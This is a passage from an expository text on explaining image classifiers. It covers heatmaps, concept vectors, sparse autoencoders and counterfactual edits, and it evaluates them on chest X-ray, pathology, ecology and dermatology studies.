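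The streaks are bright and the tint is faint. For species B, the second weight is −0.5, so the bottom-right value in its map is −1. ReLU changes that value to 0, which removes the evidence against species B from the map.

Real grids are only a little larger. The networks Selvaraju and colleagues used had 14 × 14 cells in their last layer, and software stretches this grid to the size of the image. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but Grad-CAM is worse at telling classes apart when it uses them. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map can show where a cat is without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat".

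Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gives a value to every pixel. It addresses a problem with plain gradients, which can be zero for a pixel that matters a lot. Take an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ is responsible for the whole rise. Integrated gradients chooses a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, and adds up the gradients on the straight path from it to the real image:

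$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5 and the result is $2\times0.5=1$, the full change in the output. The values for all the pixels always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

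The drawback is having to choose a baseline. Developers often use a black image, and since the formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, any pixel that is already black gets a value of exactly zero, even if it affects the prediction. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung can leave an unusually dark area. On a retinal photograph, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. They also mention that a black baseline may give cleaner pictures of edges, so their conclusion is worth checking with another baseline.

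Exact mathematics doesn't settle which map is right, either. Suppose the output is the smaller of two measurements, 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first measurement, while Shapley values, the basis of another popular method, SHAP, assign half to each. Both results sum to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

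### Telling lookalikes apart

In the bird example, the heatmap is brightest on the streaks, which add 4 to both logits and so don't affect the choice between the two species. The difference of 2 comes entirely from the tint, which the map barely shows.

We can fix this by explaining the difference between the logits. Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, so we can apply it to $y^A-y^B$ instead of $y^A$. The weight for the streaks becomes $1-1=0$, the weight for the tint becomes $0.5-(-0.5)=1$, and the map shows only the tint. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a contrastive explanation, because it explains "why A and not B" rather than only "why A", as an ordinary heatmap does.

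They tested several methods on photographs of everyday objects by blacking out the pixels each method marked and tracking the scores of the competing classes. Explanations of what separates a class from its close relatives scored much lower than explanations of broad groups, such as cars. The two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap means little, and comparing methods on the same score is more informative. On the convolutional networks, integrated gradients came last on all four of the study's scores. For contrasts between two classes on one standard network, it scored about 13.5, while Grad-CAM scored 22.6.

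Ecologists often have to separate lookalikes. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, a June 2026 review, recommend a different map for each situation:

| Situation | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Large, centred animal with clear features | Grad-CAM |
| Small or overlapping animals | Grad-CAM++ |
| Subtle differences between species, such as feather edges or ear tufts | LayerCAM |
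| High-resolution images or small species | HiResCAM |
| Borderline predictions or complex backgrounds | LIME |

LayerCAM and HiResCAM use the gradient at each position instead of averaging it over the grid, and LayerCAM can also draw on earlier layers with finer grids. That should help with a feather edge. But it doesn't make the map contrastive, so a sharper map for species A would still include the streaks that both species have. The review's recommendation is also guidance rather than an experimental finding. Its case studies involve finding seals and outlining whales, and neither tests whether LayerCAM finds the mark that separates two similar species.

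The seal study shows what heatmaps are good for. Bent and colleagues trained a detector on 1,974 drone images from Glacier Bay in Alaska. When it correctly found a seal, the maps were brightest on the lower body, near the rear flippers, so the detector was probably not relying on the ice around the animal. When it mistook a dark patch of ice for a seal, the maps highlighted the patch. The researchers attributed the error to the patch's seal-like curve. That is plausible, but the maps would look much the same if the patch's dark colour had caused the error.

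### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues ran CheXlocalize, the best-known comparison of heatmaps with experts. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarises it. The team applied seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, to networks that detect ten findings on chest X-rays. The test set contained 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined every finding, and three others independently did the same as a human benchmark.

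The study used two scores, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is how often the brightest point of the map, or the single point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the methods, but on average its overlap was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below theirs. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with elongated or irregular shapes, as expected from a 14 × 14 grid. It had higher overlap than the radiologists for two findings, consolidation (areas of lung filled with material) and atelectasis (collapsed areas of lung).

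The network could classify images accurately even when its heatmaps were poorly placed. For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, it had an AUC of 0.969, but its heatmaps had a hit rate of only 35.5%, compared with more than 90% for radiologists.

A poor score could mean that the map misrepresents a network that used the right region, or that it faithfully represents a network that used something else. The CheXlocalize team say their data cannot distinguish the two. If a classifier outperforms experts, using something else may be the reason it does better. The mammogram networks that Makino and colleagues studied relied on fine detail outside the areas radiologists had marked, so a perfectly faithful map of them would do badly on this kind of test, which measures plausibility by agreement with experts' outlines.

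Results from 2026 are similar. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, against 88.8% for radiologists. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) found that in brain scans, heatmaps often missed small tumours and, for transformers, often highlighted the border of the image. Larger models don't reliably improve the explanations, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

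Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps can be used to detect mistakes. For every positive prediction, they measured how much of the map fell on the chest, relative to the chest's share of the image. If false positives had worse-placed maps, this measure would distinguish them from true positives. At the hospital that supplied the training data, its AUC was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, about the same as guessing. The distance between the logit and the threshold, which can be calculated without a heatmap, had AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660, respectively.

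At two hospitals in Hanoi, the map measure was more informative for the convolutional network (0.618), but the logit was still better (0.685). Combining the two measures, with weights fitted at the original hospital, made error detection slightly worse in Hanoi. The map measure is crude because it ignores where on the chest the map falls, but it is close to the check a busy doctor might make when glancing at a heatmap.

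### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that needs no expert. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the heatmap at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change substantially. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

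Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation gives sharp, attractive maps, but they hardly changed when the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Positive and negative values were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were random. The outline remained partly because the method's formula multiplies the gradients by the image itself.

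Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to show fine-grained evidence, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied its heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, showed the tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears, which seemed to explain the network's choice. But Adebayo and colleagues found that this combination also hardly changed when they randomised the network's weights, so the detail that made the explanation convincing depended very little on what the network had learned.

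Researchers still use the test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a classifier of crop diseases, and the table compares its results with those for chest X-rays. A correlation of 1 means the importance ranking didn't change, and a correlation near 0 means the new map is unrelated to the old one.

| Study and network | Method | Final layer random | More layers random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues, convolutional | Grad-CAM | 0.03 | −0.01 |
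| Chapagai and colleagues, transformer | Grad-CAM | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| *FedXCrop* | Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| *FedXCrop* | SmoothGrad | 0.75 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image, partly fails. But it highlighted diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did, so judging the maps only against experts' outlines could have favoured the less faithful one.

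Passing a sanity check is only a minimum requirement. The chest X-ray maps passed but were still poor at revealing errors. Different methods also disagreed about the same predictions. For the transformer, the share of the Grad-CAM map that fell on the chest correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.22) with the same share for LIME and SHAP. Failing a check isn't conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the check that used pictures with several objects.

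A stronger check is to cover parts of the image and compare the effect on the model's answer with the heatmap. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this with heatmaps of attention weights from vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. For three versions of one model, MedGemma, the correlation between a patch's attention and the effect of covering it was between −0.05 and −0.17, so the highlighted patches tended to matter slightly less than the others. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so its heatmaps highlighted parts of an X-ray that it barely used.

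### What a location leaves out

Even a faithful, sharp heatmap may not tell an expert anything useful, as a study of hand and wrist X-rays suggests. In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict sex from X-rays of people aged 5 to 70, and it was right for 95.9% of 1,531 test images. Two radiologists tried 50 images that the network had classified correctly with complete confidence, and they scored 58% and 46%, about chance.

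The radiologists then studied other X-rays labelled with the person's sex and overlaid with heatmaps. One reviewed 70 and the other 120. They also saw training images that strongly activated the same feature maps. The heatmaps most often marked the joints at the base of the second and third metacarpals (the bones of the palm) and a small bone near the thumb in women, and the joint between the two forearm bones at the wrist in men. The radiologists could find these places but could not name any pattern that distinguished the sexes. When they retook the test on the same 50 images, they scored 58% and 42%.

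Knowing where to look was not enough for the study's two readers, but with so few, one of them still in training, the study can't show that nobody could learn the task from heatmaps. A radiologist can't tell from a mark on the base of a metacarpal whether the network responded to the width, density, angle or grain of the bone there. Grad-CAM discards this information when it adds the feature maps together. In the bird example, the 4 in the top left would be the same if the first feature map responded to the colour of the breast instead of its streaks.

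Texture is hard to show for this reason. A faithful heatmap of a REDMOD alarm might colour the whole pancreas, and the radiologist would learn only that the evidence was in the pancreas. Proportion is also hard to show because it is a relationship between places. If a classifier compares the lengths of two bones, a heatmap can mark both bones but cannot show that their ratio matters or which bone should be longer.

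A heatmap may not be able to usefully locate a colour that is spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose the tint adds 3 to the logit, spread evenly over 50 superpixels. Each contributes 0.06, so a map limited to 10 of them accounts for 0.6, or a fifth of the effect. The choice of those 10 is arbitrary, but a reader would naturally look for something special about them.

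Heatmaps are therefore most useful when the location itself is informative, such as a scanner marking in the corner of an X-ray or a flower behind a bee. For the hand X-rays, a description based on measurements may work better. Yune and colleagues mention an earlier statistical model that used eight measurements of the hand and wrist bones to identify sex in adults with 91% accuracy. The model didn't cover children and may not use the same evidence as the network, but a radiologist could take those measurements with a ruler.

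## Finding and naming features inside the classifier

Heatmaps show where in an image a classifier's evidence is, but not what that evidence consists of. To find out, researchers search the network's activations for patterns that match something a person can name. They can start with a list of concepts and search for each one, or have an algorithm find recurring patterns, which they then name.

### Searching for concepts from a list

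TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, starts with a list. To test for stripes, a researcher runs photographs with stripes and random photographs through the network and records the activations $h$ at one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction $v$ that points towards the striped set is the concept activation vector. For an image and a logit $z$, the sensitivity to stripes is

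$$S=\nabla_h z\cdot v$$

which is how fast the logit rises as the activations move in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of a category's images for which $S$ is positive. For zebras and stripes it should be close to 1.

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, showed three ways the vectors can be misleading: vectors for one concept can have different effects in different layers, they depend on where the concept appears in the example images, and concepts that often occur together get entangled. All three problems can affect the scores, so Nicolson recommends testing several layers and checking how related concepts overlap. Nicolson also developed TextCAVs, which build the vector from a written phrase and need no labelled images of the concept. But someone still has to think of the phrase, so textures that have no name will go untested.

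Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a model that answers questions about X-rays and drafts radiology reports. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 41 findings by subtracting the model's average activations for cases without the finding from those for cases with it. These directions separated new cases with and without each finding well, with a mean AUC of 0.873 for 17 chest findings and 0.895 for 24 bone and joint findings.

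That shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it. So the researchers took images without a given finding, pushed the activations along the finding's direction, and measured the logit for its name. Pushing backwards lowered the logit for all 41 findings. Pushing forwards raised it at both strengths tested for only 8 of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 others. The direction for bone cysts had an AUC of 0.985, but pushing backwards lowered the logit by 4.4 and pushing forwards lowered it by 7.4.

 

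Mall and colleagues classify such directions as reliable for suppressing a finding. But even the weaker push was as long as a typical activation vector, and a change that large might lower the logit whatever its direction. Pushes of the same length in random directions would be a useful comparison.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are hard to name because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more patterns than it has neurons, so the patterns have to share. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one image. It has an encoder, which computes the features $f$, and a decoder, which uses them to rebuild the activations:

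$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-c)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+c$$

Each feature $f_j$ has its own direction $d_j$, a column of $W_d$. Training leaves the classifier alone and adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much.

The penalty can favour the wrong features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, whose directions are (1, 0) for streaks, (0, 1) for a rusty tint and (0.6, 0.8) for a wing bar. If a bird produces the activations (3, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly with streaks at 3 and tint at 4, or with a wing bar at 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first description and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the wing bar even if the bird has streaks and a tint but no wing bar.

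Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a hard limit. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest features, and BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per image across a batch. Matryoshka autoencoders also train nested lists of features, so that a short list gives a rough reconstruction and longer ones add detail. A transcoder has the same parts but predicts activations at a different point in the network instead of reconstructing its input.

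If the classifier computes its logit directly from these activations, as $z=b+w\cdot h$, the logit splits into

$$z=b+w\cdot c+\sum_j f_j\,(w\cdot d_j)+w\cdot(h-\hat h)$$

Researchers can therefore rank features by how much each one adds, $f_j(w\cdot d_j)$. In earlier layers they use gradients in place of $w$, which makes the ranking approximate. The last term is the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It affects the decision but belongs to no feature, so naming the features doesn't explain it.

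### Naming features and switching them off

To name a feature, researchers usually give a vision-language model the images that activate the feature most strongly and ask it what the images have in common. They then check the name on other images. This check can show that the name fits the images, but not that the classifier's output depends on the feature. To test that, they set the feature to zero, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes.

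*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) names features inside a system that grades prostate cancer. Pathologists grade the tissue by how its glands are arranged, from Gleason pattern 3 to the more severe pattern 5. The system uses 2,048 sparse features, and extra training on pathologists' outlines tied 69 of them to six named arrangements. For each pattern, the researchers removed its named features and counted how many areas the network still assigned to that pattern. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched for number and activity.

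| Pattern | Named features | Change in calls, 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Random sets, same 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The named features clearly affect the grades, but about half of the pattern 4 calls remained without them. An explanation that listed only those features would leave out much of the evidence for pattern 4. Removing the pattern 3 features raised the number of pattern 4 calls by 52%, so the classifier had treated those features as evidence against pattern 4.

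This system agrees with pathologists about as well as they agree with one another, and its features were named using outlines the pathologists drew. If a classifier outperformed pathologists and its features were named the same way, any evidence the pathologists didn't know about would have to be among the unnamed features.

### What ten features leave out

The performance that a short list of features preserves is easier to measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka autoencoders on two networks' activations for 909,873 CT and MRI images. The networks were BiomedParse, built for medical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose network that learned from unlabelled pictures. The autoencoders reproduced between 89.0% and 94.1% of the variation in BiomedParse's activations ($R^2$), and ten features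 recovered 87.8% of that network's performance at recognising anatomy.

That percentage is a ratio of AUCs, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The original activations had an AUC of 0.907, so the ten features had an AUC of about 0.80 and kept about 73% of the network's advantage over guessing. For DINOv3, the ten features had an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.912 for the original activations, and kept about 61% of that network's advantage.

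For BiomedParse, most of the loss seems to occur before anyone shortens the list. The best sparse versions recovered only 90.2% of the original AUC, for an AUC of about 0.82. This can happen even when $R^2$ is high, because $R^2$ counts errors in all directions equally, while a classifier may depend heavily on a direction that varies very little. Wesp and colleagues also tested a network with random weights, and its $R^2$ reached 0.915 although its AUC was no higher than 0.651.

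The published figures are averages over tasks, so what makes up the missing performance is unknown. One plausible explanation is that it depends on rare features. In the autoencoder selected for BiomedParse, a typical feature at the coarsest level fired on about 40,000 images, and one at the finest level on about 1,200. Ten features chosen for average performance would probably leave out most of the fine ones.

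The performance lost by keeping only a few features matters a great deal when a classifier's lead over experts is small. The pancreatic cancer system that Alves and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the radiologists. If ten features kept 87.8% of the system's AUC, they would score about 0.81, so the explanation would describe a classifier worse than the radiologists. This is only an illustration, because the 87.8% figure comes from Wesp and colleagues, whose images show normal anatomy rather than disease. A direct test would run the ten-feature version on the cases that the full classifier got right and the experts got wrong.

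The automatic names did fairly well when a second run of the language model had to pick the right description of a feature from five. It chose correctly for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features, where guessing would give 20. But the test used only the 100 most consistent features from each network, and the wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random. The model could easily pick "CT of the abdomen" over four descriptions of other body parts, even if the feature responded only to the edge of one kidney. Wrong descriptions taken from very similar images would test whether a name is specific enough.

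### Features from chest X-rays

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied the method to MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They expanded its 512 activations into 8,192 features, about 30% of which never fired. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, named each feature from 15 images that activated it most and 15 that activated it moderately. It then had to use the name to separate 30 images that activated the feature from 30 that didn't.

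Twenty-one distinct names for the autoencoder's features passed 70% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, and the best reached 82%. Only two names for MedCLIP's original neurons passed 70%, but the autoencoder had 16 times as many features to draw on. Four of the 21 names were variations on "right-sided pleural effusion". The autoencoder may have split one finding into several features, or the features may differ in ways that MedGemma's names don't capture. If they differ in some unfamiliar detail, a scientist would want to know about it but couldn't learn it from the names.

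In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started from a classifier trained to detect five chest findings, so that the features would relate to its diagnoses. They trained 100 transcoders with 15,000 features each and reduced the 1.5 million candidates to about 5,000 patterns. These include 400 for medical devices and 500 for image artefacts, which could help developers find shortcuts the classifier uses. A weighted sum of 20 to 50 patterns predicts each finding.

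The design has two drawbacks for explaining a superhuman classifier. The transcoders receive the radiologist's written report along with the image, so a pattern may reflect what the radiologist wrote instead of what the classifier detected in the image. The researchers also prioritized patterns that matched known findings and anatomy, which makes the list easier to read but may discard unfamiliar patterns. The average accuracy of 0.88 is for the original classifier, and Tang and colleagues give no separate figure for the version built from patterns. They planned to add automatic naming and a review by radiologists but had not yet done either.

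### Traits that separate related species

In ecology, a useful feature often distinguishes a species from its close relatives. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, trained a sparse autoencoder on pictures from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of images of insects and other arthropods. For each species, they counted how often each feature fired and divided by the total count for all features. They did the same for its genus, the group of closely related species it belongs to, and kept a feature if it was more frequent in the species than in the genus. Software then drew boxes around the places where the feature fired, and a vision-language model described those places.

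The rule allows features that sometimes fire for related species. But it also requires a feature's frequency in the genus to exceed a threshold, which can exclude the most distinctive features. Suppose a feature makes up 1% of one species' activity and never fires for its relatives. If that species accounts for a tenth of the genus's activity, the feature's frequency in the genus is 0.1%, so the rule excludes it under the 0.3% threshold used in the main experiments.

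Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.91 with the boxes and 3.15 when the language model received only the whole pictures. The descriptions were plausible but not always distinctive. The pipeline gave the same description for two spider species, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*: "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." The features may have captured a real difference between the species that the description left out.

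The features came from DINOv2, a general-purpose network, so they show what can distinguish species in pictures, not what a particular species classifier uses. Training the classifier BioCLIP on the descriptions raised its accuracy on another insect collection from 34.8% to 39.9%, but training on the same pictures with only species names raised accuracy to 39.6%.

### Features that people cannot name

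In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand such features. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision networks and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Each participant studied nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words.

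Clicks scored 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The four general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of those four networks' features also fitted the images less well and agreed less with one another. DINOv2 had the lowest click score, but participants were more confident in their descriptions of its features than in those of any other network's features.

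The best predictor of a network's score was how concentrated its features were. Features that fired in one small area were easier to understand than features spread across the picture. This suggests that classifiers like REDMOD, whose evidence is spread through an organ, will be harder to explain. The study may understate the problem, because it excluded features that fired on more than 10% of image patches.

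Colin and colleagues suggest that some of these features may be "superhuman", meaning useful for the task but hard for a person to understand. Their data don't establish this. Interpretability had no significant correlation with performance, but six networks are too few to rule one out. In addition, the participants were members of the public looking at everyday photographs, and a radiologist might recognise more in an X-ray.

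### Features that change when training is repeated

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, so a second run can produce different features. A feature that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a discovery. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match in the new one.

An unstable feature may still be part of something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information relevant to predictions, and that unstable ones have little effect individually. But the unstable features tended to lie in the same region of activation space each time, much as two maps can cover the same ground with differently angled grids. These features mostly responded to surface details of text, so the result may not apply to images.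 If it does, hundreds of small texture effects could be reproducible only as a group, and researchers would need to switch off the whole group to measure its influence.

Better training may make features more consistent, as *Aligned Training* (2026) reports for a language model. The paper attributes the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal autoencoder, to runs that shared a starting point. Researchers can also check whether the named result is stable even if the features aren't. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their training seven times, including three runs with new autoencoders. The accuracy of five of their six tissue maps changed by less than 0.01, but for comedonecrosis, a pattern of dead tissue inside tumour glands, the AUC ranged from 0.719 to 0.860.

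### Features that match a label for the wrong reason

A feature that responds to dark wings can fire on nearly every bird with a striped belly, because those birds also tend to have dark wings. Naming it "striped belly" would be wrong, even though the feature matches the labels and perhaps influences the classifier. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested for this error in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast. A correctly named feature should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears.

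For TopK autoencoders, features matched the labels better as the list grew to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked while the list was still short and then fell sharply. The autoencoder with the best label match could therefore have worse names for its features. Small groups of features matched attributes better than single features did, as we would expect if the autoencoder splits "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for the belly.

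Klotz and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, much as Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks to test heatmaps. One popular measure of whether a feature has a single meaning was almost the same for trained and untrained autoencoders on both image collections, and another was almost the same on the bird pictures. The response to edited images fell almost to zero in the untrained autoencoders, so it was a much better sign that an autoencoder had learned something. However, this test requires an attribute that people can label and an editor can change, and neither may be possible with unfamiliar evidence.

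## Showing the evidence with counterfactual images

Klotz and colleagues edited bird photographs to check whether features had the right names, but they had to choose in advance which attribute to change. A counterfactual image is a realistic copy of an image, edited so that the classifier's output changes. Software searches for an edit that does this, and people then work out what it changed.

Counterfactual images can reveal evidence that a heatmap misses. Dermatologists judge a mole partly by its darkness, its number of colours and the arrangement of its pigment, which all occupy the same patch of skin. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, applied three heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, to a melanoma classifier. They learned only that the classifier might focus on the lesion, and this finding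 varied by method. In counterfactual images of the same lesions, a higher melanoma score came with darker pigment, more colours, redness and a blue-white veil.

### What counts as the smallest edit

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original image and $t$ the output we want. Most methods look for an edited image $\tilde x$ that makes a sum like this one small:

$$\lambda_1\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x),t\big)+\lambda_2\,d(\tilde x,x)+\lambda_3\,r(\tilde x)$$

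Here $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the target, $d$ how far the edit is from the original, and $r$ how unrealistic the edit looks. The weights $\lambda$ balance these terms. Without $d$, the software could return a photograph of somebody else's skin, and without $r$ it would often find an adversarial example, in which pixel changes too faint for people to see still change the classifier's answer.

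The smallest edit doesn't necessarily change the evidence that mattered most. The made-up scan from the first section has a logit of 1, to which two familiar signs contribute 1 each and 300 texture measurements contribute 0.01 each. If each sign and measurement has the value 1, its contribution equals its weight. To bring the logit down to 0 with the smallest sum of squared changes, the edit lowers each value in proportion to its weight, so each sign falls by 0.49 and each texture measurement by 0.005. Texture supplied 3 of the 5 points in favour of cancer but accounts for only 1.5% of the edit's effect, so anyone comparing the two images would see only the familiar signs fade.

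The result is very different if the texture measurements always rise and fall together in real tissue. A generator that has learned this can treat them as a single quality with a weight of 3. The smallest edit then lowers that quality by 0.27 and each sign by 0.09, and texture accounts for 82% of the effect. So whether a counterfactual image reveals fine-grained evidence depends on both the classifier and how the generator represents images.

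### Training a generator against a classifier

DeGrave and colleagues adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ edits images, and the discriminator $Q$ tries to tell the edits from real photographs. The classifier's score, from 0 to 1, is split into ten bins. Given an image $x$ and a target bin $c$, the generator produces $\tilde x=G(x,c)$, and training reduces the average of

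$$-Q(\tilde x)+3\Big(\lVert x-G(x,b)\rVert_1+\lVert x-G(\tilde x,b)\rVert_1\Big)+D_{KL}\big(t_c\,\Vert\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

The first term is low when the discriminator classifies the edit as a real photograph. The middle term keeps the edit close to the original indirectly, by requiring the generator to reproduce the original when nothing needs to change and to recover it from the edited copy. Here $b$ is the original's own bin, and the double bars denote the sum of the pixel differences. The last term compares the classifier's score with $t_c$, the centre of the target bin.

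The earlier version of the method gave the middle term a weight of 100. The team lowered it to 3, which let them see the differences between the edits. This was reasonable, since an invisible edit is useless to a dermatologist, but it means that the size of the edits depended partly on what people could see.

They also changed the discriminator. The earlier version compared each edit with real images that had received the target score. Suppose melanoma photographs often contain a ruler. The generator could then make its "malignant" edits more convincing by adding rulers, even if the classifier ignored them. The new discriminator compares edits with real images of every kind, so adding a ruler no longer makes an edit more convincing.

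To test the change, the team trained a classifier on photographs without red dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma photograph used to train the generators. The old version altered the dot when it edited an image, which would have suggested that the classifier relied on the dot. The new version left the dot alone. This is good evidence that the method can avoid irrelevant edits, although a dot in the corner is easier to separate from a lesion than lighting or skin tone would be.

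*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves out the classifier. Its method learns what distinguishes two sets of images, such as images of healthy people and of patients, and swaps only those properties. He and Gori present this as a way to avoid a classifier's biases, including its shortcuts. That could suit a scientist studying the disease, but a developer checking a classifier needs to see its shortcuts. The method could also pick up a red dot that appeared only in patients' images, whether or not any classifier used it.

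### Auditing five skin classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved in Europe
- Scanoma, a phone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another phone app
- SIIM-ISIC, a reduced version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

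They trained separate generators for dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying skin scope, and for ordinary clinical photographs. They edited each original image to produce one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other helps cancel out any change that the generator makes to every image.

The team kept an original image only if its edits passed a quality check for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical ones. Two dermatologists independently compared the edits in each pair, without knowing which was which or which classifier was involved. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences, using their own words for the first 100 pairs each. The team then turned those words into a menu but still allowed free text. Twenty pairs took about half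 an hour, so all 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

| Attribute | Effect on the melanoma score |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually higher, but lower for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually higher |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Higher for some classifiers, especially SIIM-ISIC |
| Darker surrounding skin | Higher in clinical photographs |
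| Pinker surrounding skin | Lower for DeepDerm, higher for Scanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Higher or lower, depending on the classifier |
| More prominent skin grooves | Lower for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

Dermatologists use the first three attributes, but the team found no literature establishing the background attributes as common signs of melanoma. Some of these may still be informative, since brown spots can reflect sun exposure and skin grooves can indicate where on the body a lesion is. A pink tint across the whole image almost certainly comes from the lighting or the camera.

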